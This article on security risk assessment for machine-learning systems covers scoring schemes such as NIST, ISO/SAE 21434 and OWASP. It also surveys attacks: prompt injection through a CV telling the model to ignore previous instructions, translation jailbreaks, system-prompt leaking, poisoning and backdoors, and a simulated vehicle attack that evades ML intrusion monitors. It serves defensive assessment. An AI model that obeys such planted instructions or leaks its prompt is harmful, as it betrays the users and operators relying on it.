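# Estimating how likely an attack on a machine-learning system is: attacker knowledge and practical difficulty in security risk assessment

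## Attacks on machine learning and the meaning of risk

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its core is a mathematical model. Developers supply a large set of training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit those data. The finished model then processes new inputs. Spam filters, face recognition, chatbots and road-sign recognition in cars all work this way.

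People attack machine-learning systems for money, revenge, fame or a competitor's secrets, and an organisation that runs one has to decide which attacks deserve its attention. The standard way to decide is a security risk assessment, in which an assessor rates each attack by how much harm it would do and how likely it is. For machine learning, likelihood is usually harder to rate than harm, because it depends on what the attacker knows about the model, what the attacker can access, and how much work the attack takes against the deployed system.

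### The main families of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, but not the model, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, and researchers had shown by 2004 that simple spam filters have this weakness. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such alterations that also worked on neural networks, the kind of model behind most current systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites physical cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer pass for somebody else.

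Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters training data so that the model misbehaves. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter on messages that users mark as harmless. A spammer with enough accounts can mark spam as harmless, which trains the filter to accept it. In a variant called a backdoor, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose in advance.

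Model stealing means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by using its outputs. For example, a rival might sign up for a paid image-labelling service, send it many pictures, and train a model on the labels it returns. An attacker can also use the copy as a surrogate model, a stand-in for preparing evasion attacks on the original.

Other attacks reveal information about the training data. Membership inference tells an attacker whether a particular record was in the training set, which can reveal a person's diagnosis if the set consists of patients with one disease. Model inversion reconstructs features of the data. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who knows a person's name and can only query a face-recognition service, but still recovers a recognisable picture of that person's face.

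Prompt injection is an attack on large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant, who never logs in to the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

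### Threat models, knowledge and access

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The applicant with the doctored CV wants an interview, knows almost nothing about the system (not even which model the recruiter uses), and controls only one document. An attack by a disgruntled engineer at the company that built the recruiting tool would need a different threat model, which could lead to a very different rating.

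Researchers usually label attacks by how much the attacker knows. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and the settings its developers used in training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resemble the training data. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

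The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" are not used consistently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, classifies attacks that query the target as grey-box and reserves black-box for attacks prepared entirely on a surrogate. NIST classifies both as black-box. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) reports that some studies claim a black-box setting but assume a grey-box one. An assessor who reads "black-box" in a paper's summary therefore still has to find out whether the attacker queried the target, how many queries were sent, and what the target returned.

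None of these labels determines what the attacker can do. NIST's taxonomy lists capabilities separately from knowledge: control over the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs the model receives in use, and the source code, and the ability to send queries. An attacker often has knowledge without access, or access without knowledge. Anyone can download an openly published model and read every parameter, but this doesn't let them alter the copy a bank runs, or even send it an input. Someone who knows nothing about a model can change its training data by editing a web page that a developer later collects. An attacker who can read the source code but not change it may still gain what a stronger white-box attack requires.

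Two attackers who can supply inputs may face very different amounts of work. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access examination of deployed systems with millions of users. They contrast a customer of a cloud service, who uploads an image file and can set every pixel, with someone who must put an object in front of a camera. The customer can replace the picture with another. The second attacker needs a projector in the right place, or a printed patch whose design takes detailed knowledge of the model.

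### Risk as impact and likelihood

Risk is the harm an attack would cause, weighted by how likely the attack is to happen and succeed. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 for information systems in general, estimates this likelihood in three steps. The assessor first estimates the chance that someone starts the attack, based on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The assessor then estimates the chance that the attack, once started, does harm, based on the system's weaknesses and circumstances. For instance, an attack over the network is unlikely to harm a machine with no network connection. Finally, the assessor combines the two estimates into an overall likelihood.

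Both estimates need a stated period, such as the next six months or the next year. Without one, "likely" means little. An attack with a steady 5% chance of succeeding each year has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten years.

The guide offers a scale of five levels for each part and a table for combining them. Take an attack that an adversary is almost certain to try but that is highly unlikely to do harm. Its overall likelihood comes out as low, and so does that of an attack that would almost certainly do harm but that hardly anyone would start. A second table, the risk matrix, sets this overall likelihood against impact. The top two levels of likelihood lead to the same risks, so they share a column here:

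| Impact | Likelihood very low | Likelihood low | Likelihood moderate | Likelihood high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low impact | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Low impact | Very low | Low | Low | Low |
| Moderate impact | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| High impact | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Very high impact | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

The likelihood estimate matters most towards the bottom of the table, where impact is highest. The risk from an attack with very high impact ranges from low to very high, depending on its likelihood. An assessor could skip the estimate for an attack with very low impact, because the risk is the same at every likelihood.

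The levels are rough. NIST explains in a footnote to the guide that these likelihoods are scores assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not likelihoods in the statistical sense. On the guide's hundred-point scale, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so two attacks can both be rated "moderate" even if one scores more than three times as high as the other. Under the guide, organisations can also choose their own factors and how to combine them.

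### Why a 95% success rate is not a 95% likelihood

Papers on attacks seldom report the kind of likelihood used in that matrix. They report a success rate, the share of attempts that worked in an experiment. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate that is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions. Because the researchers carry out the attack themselves under conditions they have arranged, the success rate does not measure how likely a real attacker is to attempt the attack or to have those conditions.

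The missing pieces can be written as a chain of three factors:

Likelihood = A × C × S

Here A is the chance that somebody attempts the attack during the period. C is the chance that the attack's preconditions hold, given an attempt. For example, the attacker may need a copy of the model or a way to get a physical object in front of the camera. S is the chance of success given both an attempt and its preconditions. A success rate reported in a paper is evidence only about S. In the NIST guide's terms, A is the chance of initiation, while C and S together make up most of the chance that an attempt does harm.

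In an invented example, a paper reports that specially printed glasses fool a face-recognition gate 95% of the time if the attacker has the model's parameters. A firm that uses such a gate estimates a 10% chance that someone will try this in the coming year, and a 20% chance that such a person has the parameters and can get past the guard in odd glasses. The likelihood of a successful attack is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.019, or about 2%. A crude prompt injection against the same firm's recruiting tool works 40% of the time if the tool reads hidden text. The firm estimates a 90% chance that an applicant will try it within the year and an 80% chance that the tool reads hidden text, so the likelihood is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.288, or about 29%. The prompt injection is about fifteen times as likely to succeed against this firm, even though its success rate is less than half that of the glasses.

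By the same arithmetic, if researchers made the glasses work every time, the likelihood would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%. If the gate's maker published the model and C rose to 90%, the likelihood would rise to about 8.6%. Surveys of what outsiders can reach in deployed systems are therefore at least as useful to an assessor as a more precise estimate of the success rate.

Each factor in the multiplication is conditional on the ones before it. C should therefore be the share of would-be attackers who meet the preconditions. This may be much higher than the share of the general public who do, because people tend to attempt attacks they already have the means to carry out. An assessor who multiplies averages from unrelated sources will often get an answer that is too low.

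A published success rate can also understate S, because real attackers may try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. Real tries are rarely independent, and a system can cut an attacker off. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at first against the deployed systems they examined, even with full knowledge of the software and the model, so they suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. S should therefore be the chance of success within the number of tries the system allows.

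The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, on three small open models. One technique translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) when success meant that the reply contained no stock phrase of refusal, but in 4 when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 final replies from one of the models, and 31 were merely the request translated back into English. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone does not prove which judge is wrong, but a reply that only translates the request harms nobody, and the 96% would be badly misleading in a risk assessment.

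*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks that had worked on academic models against the sign-recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks reached 100% success against particular functions of particular systems, but overall success rates were much lower than the earlier literature suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they detect a sign, keep it in memory by its position, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign presumably has to fool the camera during the car's whole approach.

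### Why general security methods needed adapting

The split between attempt and harm applies to machine learning just as it does to ordinary software, but estimating the two parts is difficult. Breier and colleagues argued in 2020 that existing risk frameworks did not extend naturally to the new weaknesses, and Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks on ML Systems*, wrote that frameworks made for enterprise software were "no longer very suitable". Breier and colleagues trace the problem to how people build these systems. A tester can check ordinary software against its specification, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, its inputs are too large and varied to test exhaustively, and even a good model makes some errors.

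The contrast is clearest with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the user's text to the database in a form that it never treats as a command. David C points out that a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, since it takes both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact instead.

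In the experience of Evtimov and colleagues, other standard remedies work little better. Inputs are hard to validate when nobody has defined a valid input. A picture of a stop sign on a poster, for example, is still a good picture of a stop sign. Publishing a system's design lets outsiders find its flaws, but publishing a model also gives attackers the most efficient way to compute an evasion. A patch may have to wait because other software relies on the old model's outputs. Some firms run the old version alongside the new one until they have collected enough new data.

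This changes how long an estimate of S stays high. When a vendor fixes a coding error, the matching attack has almost no chance of working on an updated machine, but a weakness that a model has learned usually remains after it is discovered. Retraining may make the attack harder, but NIST notes that the widely used algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers rely on, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. A defender can therefore seldom set S to zero, and much of the estimate then depends on who would try the attack, what they would need, and what it would cost them.

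## Rating an attack by the effort it demands

Carmakers can judge how feasible an attack is with a points system from product certification. In the methodology of Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, an evaluator tries to break into the product while playing an attacker of a stated strength, called the attack potential. The methodology is also published as ISO/IEC 18045. Assessors who follow ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, instead add up the attack potential that an attack would require. The more points it needs, the lower they rate its feasibility.

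### Five factors and their points

The score has five parts. Elapsed time is how long an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Specialist expertise is the skill these steps require. Knowledge of the item depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attack needs. The window of opportunity is how easily and for how long the attacker can access the target. Equipment ranges from standard tools to ones made specially for the attack.

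| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

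The assessor adds the five scores and looks up the total. Certification uses five bands of attack potential, and the vehicle standard merges the lowest two:

| Total points | Attack potential in certification | Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

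The two scales run in opposite directions, so an attack that takes "high" attack potential has low feasibility.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reproduce the same points and feasibility bands from the vehicle standard, where they are only an example. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which sets out the certification bands, instead gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while the vehicle standard gives 17. That 7-point difference is enough to move an attack from one side of the Medium band to the other.

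The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV needs an afternoon, no special skill, public knowledge and a word processor, and can apply whenever there is a vacancy. That attack scores 0 or 1, which is rated High. For the printed glasses that fool a face-recognition gate, an assessor might allow a month (4), an expert (6), a moderate window to get past the guard (4) and standard equipment (0). If the attack also needs model parameters that the maker keeps strictly confidential (11), the total is 25, or Very Low. If the maker has published the model, the knowledge score falls to 0 and the total to 14, which is Medium. The attack is white-box in both cases, but the scores differ because the knowledge factor measures how hard the information is to get.

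### From feasibility to a risk value

Feasibility then takes the place that likelihood has in NIST's matrix. Assessors rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, money, operation and privacy. The standard's example matrix, as Unger and colleagues reproduce it, turns the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
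|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Unger and colleagues avoid calling the feasibility rating a "probability" because, like NIST's likelihood scores, it is not a statistical chance. Some standards use that name for it.

When several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest one. Protecting a model's parameters therefore does little to lower the feasibility rating if an attacker can do the same damage without them.

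Assessors don't have to use points at all. The standard offers two other examples, and Breier and Hou show that both give every attack requiring physical access the lowest rating. One looks only at where the attacker has to be: an attack over a network rates High, one from an adjacent network Medium, a local one Low and a physical one Very Low. The other borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws, and multiplies four numbers:

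Exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's position, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to take part. Physical access sets V at 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so exploitability cannot exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 is rated Very Low. Under either approach, an open debug port that exposes a secret key shared by a whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a hardened chip. The points system can rate them differently, and it is the only one of the three approaches with a separate entry for what the attacker has to know.

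### A lane-keeping attack with and without design data

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows in a simulation how much that entry can matter. The target is a lane-keeping system, which steers a car by its measured position in the lane. An attacker who is already on the car's internal network falsifies that measurement, and the car leaves its lane while the reported position stays inside it. Five of the network's seven intrusion monitors are machine-learning models trained on normal traffic, so the attack is partly an evasion attack.

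ud din and Ahmed compared two attackers. One has confidential design data, including how the car moves and how its software estimates its position. The other has no design data and works only from recorded network traffic. The simulated vehicle, a light electric one, changes lanes at 20 km/h in a run of 12 seconds, and the attack starts after 2.4 seconds. Averaged over three runs, both attackers pushed it about 1.25 m off course, when 0.9 m was enough to leave the lane, and kept it outside for about 9.2 of the remaining 9.6 seconds. The monitors were set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal samples. During either attack, none raised an alarm on more than 2.4%.

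The physical effect is practically equal, but the scores are far apart:

| Factor | With confidential design data | Without design data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 (up to a month) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge | 7 (confidential) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 21 (Low) | 8 (High) |
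| Risk value at severe impact | 3 | 5 |

ud din and Ahmed attribute the 13-point drop to removing the knowledge requirement. The knowledge factor itself accounts for only 7 of those points. If it alone fell to 0, the total would be 14, which is Medium, with a risk value of 4. The second step up, to High, needs the lower scores for time and expertise as well. Either of these would be enough, since each takes off 3 points and 14 is the lowest total in the Medium band.

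The lower scores are plausible because the attacker without design data doesn't have to discover a new weakness, and the preparation uses standard statistical methods that are not specific to vehicles. But unlike the displacement and the alarm rates, which were measured, the scores are judgements about effort, and nobody timed an expert and a proficient attacker at work.

The order of the two attacks is more reliable than their bands. The attack without design data demands no more than the other on any of the five factors, and Breier and Hou point out that such a comparison holds whatever points a company assigns to the levels. The bands also depend on the window of opportunity, which ud din and Ahmed rate as moderate because the attacker has to record normal traffic and then keep a position from which to change one measurement. An assessor who rated the window difficult would add 6 points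 to both totals, making the attack without design data Medium at 14 and the other Very Low at 27.

### Attacks that the monitors catch

ud din and Ahmed also simulated four cruder attacks, which block the position measurement, replace it with random values, replay old values or freeze it. With severe impact and High feasibility, all four get a risk value of 5, the same as the attack without design data that hardly registers on the monitors. Yet for each of the four, at least one monitor raised an alarm on between 66% and 100% of samples. None of the five factors records this difference.

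Their correction starts from a formula that the standard offers as an alternative to the matrix, R = 1 + I·F, where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility. At severe impact, I·F comes to 4 for High feasibility and 2 for Low, which gives the same 5 and 3 as the matrix. ud din and Ahmed add an evasion factor E, the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag:

R = 1 + I·F·E

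| Attack | Risk value without detection | E | Risk value with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without design data | 5 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| With design data | 3 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Frozen measurement | 5 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| Replayed values | 5 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 5 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Blocked measurement | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The correction changes the numbers and moves the attack that needs confidential design data from below the four crude attacks in the ranking to above them.

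E should not be read as the chance that an attack goes unnoticed. The simulated system takes a thousand samples a second, so a monitor that flags 66% of them would raise more than 6,000 alarms while the measurement is frozen. Anyone watching would notice, so a factor of 0.34 greatly overstates the attack's chance of going unnoticed. But an alarm alone doesn't keep the car on course. Random values set off alarms on nearly every sample and still pushed the car almost 25 m off course. A risk value of 1.01 for that attack is right only if something reacts to the alarm quickly enough to keep the car in its lane. A better factor would be based on how often the car responds in time, which requires testing the whole vehicle, not only its monitors.

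### Disagreements over the scores

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a parts supplier's first months of using the standard, including the difficulty of rating feasibility realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou, it singles out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand in very different ways. *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this factor by simulation instead of expert judgement. One of its criticisms, according to Breier and Hou, is that the factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones.

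In an example from Breier and Hou, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that a car's computer runs on its software at start-up or during an update. The feasibility rating can depend heavily on the window of opportunity. If the attacker owns the car, or has bought the same part second-hand, the window is unlimited and the total is 11, or High. For someone in a repair workshop, the window is moderate and the total is 15, or Medium. For a stranger who would have to remove the part and put it back unnoticed, the window is difficult and the total is 21, or Low. These totals assume the attacker is repeating a published attack. The first person to work it out would score 27, or Very Low, even with unlimited access. If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4 across these cases.

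So an assessor has to say who the attacker is before scoring the window. For machine learning, the equivalent of the second-hand part would be a copy of the model that the attacker can run at home. The copy gives the attacker unlimited time to prepare an attack, but they may still have only a moment in front of the camera to carry it out, and a single score for the window has to cover both.

The time scale can also change a rating over a single week, and few assessors can estimate an attacker's schedule that closely. An attack that takes four weeks scores 4, and one that takes five weeks scores 17. If an expert needs only public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, the extra week raises the total from 10 to 23 and lowers the rating from High to Low.

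Adding separate scores can also count one obstacle more than once, because hard-to-get information, scarce skills and long preparation often go together, as in the lane-keeping study. HEAVENS, another vehicle-security method, leaves out elapsed time because its developers consider it secondary to the other factors. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) takes the same view and calculates time as half the sum of the other four scores. The resulting ratings matched those from HEAVENS in 189 of the 256 possible combinations of those four factors and differed by one band in the rest.

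The formula assumes that time follows from the other factors, so that agreement is not evidence that it does. In effect, the formula multiplies the sum of the other four scores by 1.5 to get the total. For the lane-keeping attacker with design data, it gives 8.5 points for time, where ud din and Ahmed gave 4. This raises the total from 21 to 25.5 and would lower the rating from Low to Very Low. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to differ in how they score the four factors, and say that no counting system can remove this uncertainty.

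Assessors also have to decide how to score an attack with several steps. Unger and colleagues add the points of steps that must all succeed. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses language models to score the five factors. For an attack with several steps, the software takes the highest score on each factor. Two steps that each have the scores of the lane-keeping attack without design data would total 16 under the first rule, which is Medium, and 8 under the second, which is High. Adding makes sense for equipment if each step needs a different device, but an attacker with the skill for one step doesn't need to acquire it again for the next. The software also lets users adjust the scales, because these vary between regions, companies and products.

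Simpler scoring has the same problem. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes a method that rates feasibility from two three-level attributes instead of five factors. For a Bluetooth spoofing attack, the method gave a risk value of 3, while the standard's worked example gives 4. Breier and Hou report that Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models for automated driving in 2024, concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

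### Motive and the size of the attacker group

Even a perfect effort score would not measure an attacker's motive. In the chain A × C × S, the points mainly help estimate C, the chance that an attacker meets the preconditions, and partly S, the chance of success. They help estimate A, the chance that somebody tries, only to the extent that hard work puts people off. Blocking the lane-keeping system's measurement scores a single point, but an assessor can't infer from that whether anyone wants to do it. An owner who wants to defeat a speed limiter has a motive and unlimited time with the car, while a passing stranger has neither.

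The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, fills part of this gap. It estimates likelihood from eight factors, four about the attackers and four about the weakness, each scored from 0 to 9. Higher scores mean a more likely attack, the reverse of how attack potential is scored. The last column has illustrative scores for the applicant with the doctored CV.

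| Factor | Options and scores | CV attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skill level | None 1, some technical skills 3, advanced user 5, network and programming 6, security penetration 9 | 1 |
| Motive | Low or no reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 | 4 |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources needed 0, special access 4, some access 7, none 9 | 9 |
| Group size | Only developers or administrators 2, people on the internal network 4, partners 5, anyone with a login 6, anyone on the internet 9 | 9 |
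| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1, difficult 3, easy 7, automated tools available 9 | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1, difficult 3, easy 5, automated tools available 9 | 5 |
| Awareness | Unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public knowledge 9 | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection 1, logged and reviewed 3, logged without review 8, not logged 9 | 8 |

The assessor averages the scores. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. OWASP's example averages 4.375, which is medium, and the CV attack averages 6.5, which is high.

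The intrusion-detection factor covers part of what ud din and Ahmed found missing from the vehicle standard. Its score also depends on whether anybody acts on the evidence, so logs that nobody reviews score 8, almost as bad as no logs.

The skill factor is more doubtful. In ISO/SAE 21434, expertise means the skill an attack requires, so an attack that a layman can carry out is more feasible. OWASP instead scores the skill the attackers have. The applicant gets a 1 for having no technical skills, which pulls the average down even though the attack needs none. With a security professional in the applicant's place, the same attack would average 7.5. A contributor to OWASP's discussion page *Talk:How to value the real risk* objects that a one-click attack a baby could run deserves the top score for skill. The methodology now opens with a disclaimer that mentions years of debate over this factor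 and points readers to alternatives, including NIST's guide. An assessor needs the difference between the skill required and the skill available, and neither method scores that directly.

Motive and group size affect the result less than the table suggests. Each is one of eight factors averaged with equal weight, so changing the applicant's motive from no reward to a high reward raises the result only from 6.125 to 7.125, and both count as high. An attack that nobody has a reason to try can therefore still get a high likelihood. OWASP allows assessors to weight the factors and recommends adjusting the scores until the results match the ratings of a team of experts.

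## What outsiders know and can reach in deployed systems

Scores for attacker knowledge and access are only as accurate as the assessor's estimate of what outsiders can obtain. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build machine-learning systems and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers.

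### A survey of 271 practitioners

The researchers recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups, and excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. An anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions was filled in by 271 people, 201 completely and 70 partly. About half had models in production. The percentages are shares of all 271, so missing answers lower them.

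Four questions covered whether a third party, meaning anyone at all, could access the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model's parameters.

| What outsiders could access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Inputs only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the parameters | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
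| Rarer combinations | 3.4% |
| At least one of the four answers missing | 25.1% |

Of the 203 people who answered all four questions, about 52% let outsiders at least query the model and see its outputs, and about a third gave them nothing.

White-box evasion requires both the model and a way to submit inputs. Outsiders had both in 4.1% of cases, or about 11 systems. Black-box evasion doesn't require the model, and the conditions for it held in 34.6% of cases, about eight times as many.

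A backdoor attack normally requires access to the training data and, later, a way to submit an input that contains the trigger. Outsiders had both in 4.7% of cases. This figure probably understates the opportunity because it covers only direct access to the finished training set. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it first. And 48.1% of all respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further, and that model could already have contained a backdoor.

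### What papers assume

Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that respondents allow. They took the attack figures from earlier literature surveys.

| Queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
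| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most of the evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any respondents set a limit in that range. In practice, outsiders get either very few queries or as many as they like. An attack that needs 100 queries would fit within the limits of about 29% of respondents, and one that needs 100,000 would fit within the limits of about 17%. Reducing the queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 100 therefore adds only 12 percentage points to the share of systems it can reach. Reducing them further to a handful would add up to 15 more. Grosse and colleagues point out that an owner can easily introduce a limit, so an assessor shouldn't treat the current one as permanent.

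Papers on poisoning also tend to assume more control over training data than an outsider is likely to have. Grosse and colleagues took 16 of them from a survey of the field. The attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data in 13 of these, and more in the other three. In 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% in 20 and less in the other 12. But 30.3% of respondents used no data from public sources, and 20.4% used some but less than 10%. At most 10.7% fell in the 10% to 30% range, and about a fifth didn't answer. Even these figures overstate how much an attacker could alter, because someone who can edit a few web pages controls only a small part of the public data in a training set.

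### What the survey leaves open

The answers are self-reports, so they cover only the routes practitioners know about. The questionnaire also counted a company's clients, like its employees, as insiders, so an attacker who signs up as a paying customer may have access that the third-party figures leave out. Each system counts equally, regardless of how many people use it. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the figure for white-box evasion. Grosse and colleagues also asked how easily respondents would detect an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

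In the chain A × C × S, C is the chance that an attacker meets the preconditions. The survey is relevant to C, but it measures the share of systems that are open to anyone, not the share of would-be attackers who have access to one particular system. The owner of that system can learn more by checking its settings than from the survey. The survey is more useful for judging whether a published attack threatens many organisations or few.

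### Language-model deployments

The survey predates most business use of language models. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents and external customers of 40%, and 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and 14 used models without further training. Respondents to the 2025 survey probably skew towards the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues also advise against reading the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, because the study covers only a few months in a fast-changing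 field.

An outsider can't read the parameters of a vendor's closed model, but can often buy access to the same model and practice an attack on it. The outsider still lacks the rest of the application, most importantly the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions to the model.

System prompts seldom stay secret for long. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 public applications on each of six commercial platforms, using only the ordinary user interface. Depending on the platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications revealed their system prompts. The researchers counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least 7 of 10 attempts returned consistent text and two reviewers agreed. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure.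 Every leaked prompt showed how the application worked, and 1.6% contained secrets such as access keys. For a public application of this kind, an assessor should score the system prompt as public knowledge, however the developer has classified it.

Outsiders can also reach a chatbot through the text it reads. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites and found them on more than 10,000 sites. Fifteen can load a site's pages into the chatbot's reference material without separating the owner's text from text written by strangers. In a manual check of randomly chosen online shops, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to third-party content such as customer reviews. Anyone who can post a review on such a site can attempt a prompt injection without using the chatbot. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 sites, also failed to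 check that the conversation history from a visitor's browser was genuine, so visitors could forge messages that carried the owner's authority. Both site counts are somewhat high, because only 125 of 200 sites visited for the study had a working chatbot. The maker of the most widely used plugin has since fixed critical flaws.

Some organisations run models on their own servers and leave them reachable from the internet, often because the software does so by default. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 publicly reachable services in April 2025. Nearly half ran Ollama, a program for hosting language models. In a sample of 384 Ollama services, 80% answered requests without asking for a password, and 75% listed the models they held. For Open WebUI, another common program, only 0.5% answered without a password, so a reachable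 service isn't necessarily open to use. The total is also a poor count of separate deployments, because it includes general programming tools and because, in one case, more than 6,000 services shared two internet addresses.

### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, divide machine-learning systems by what their users can see of them.

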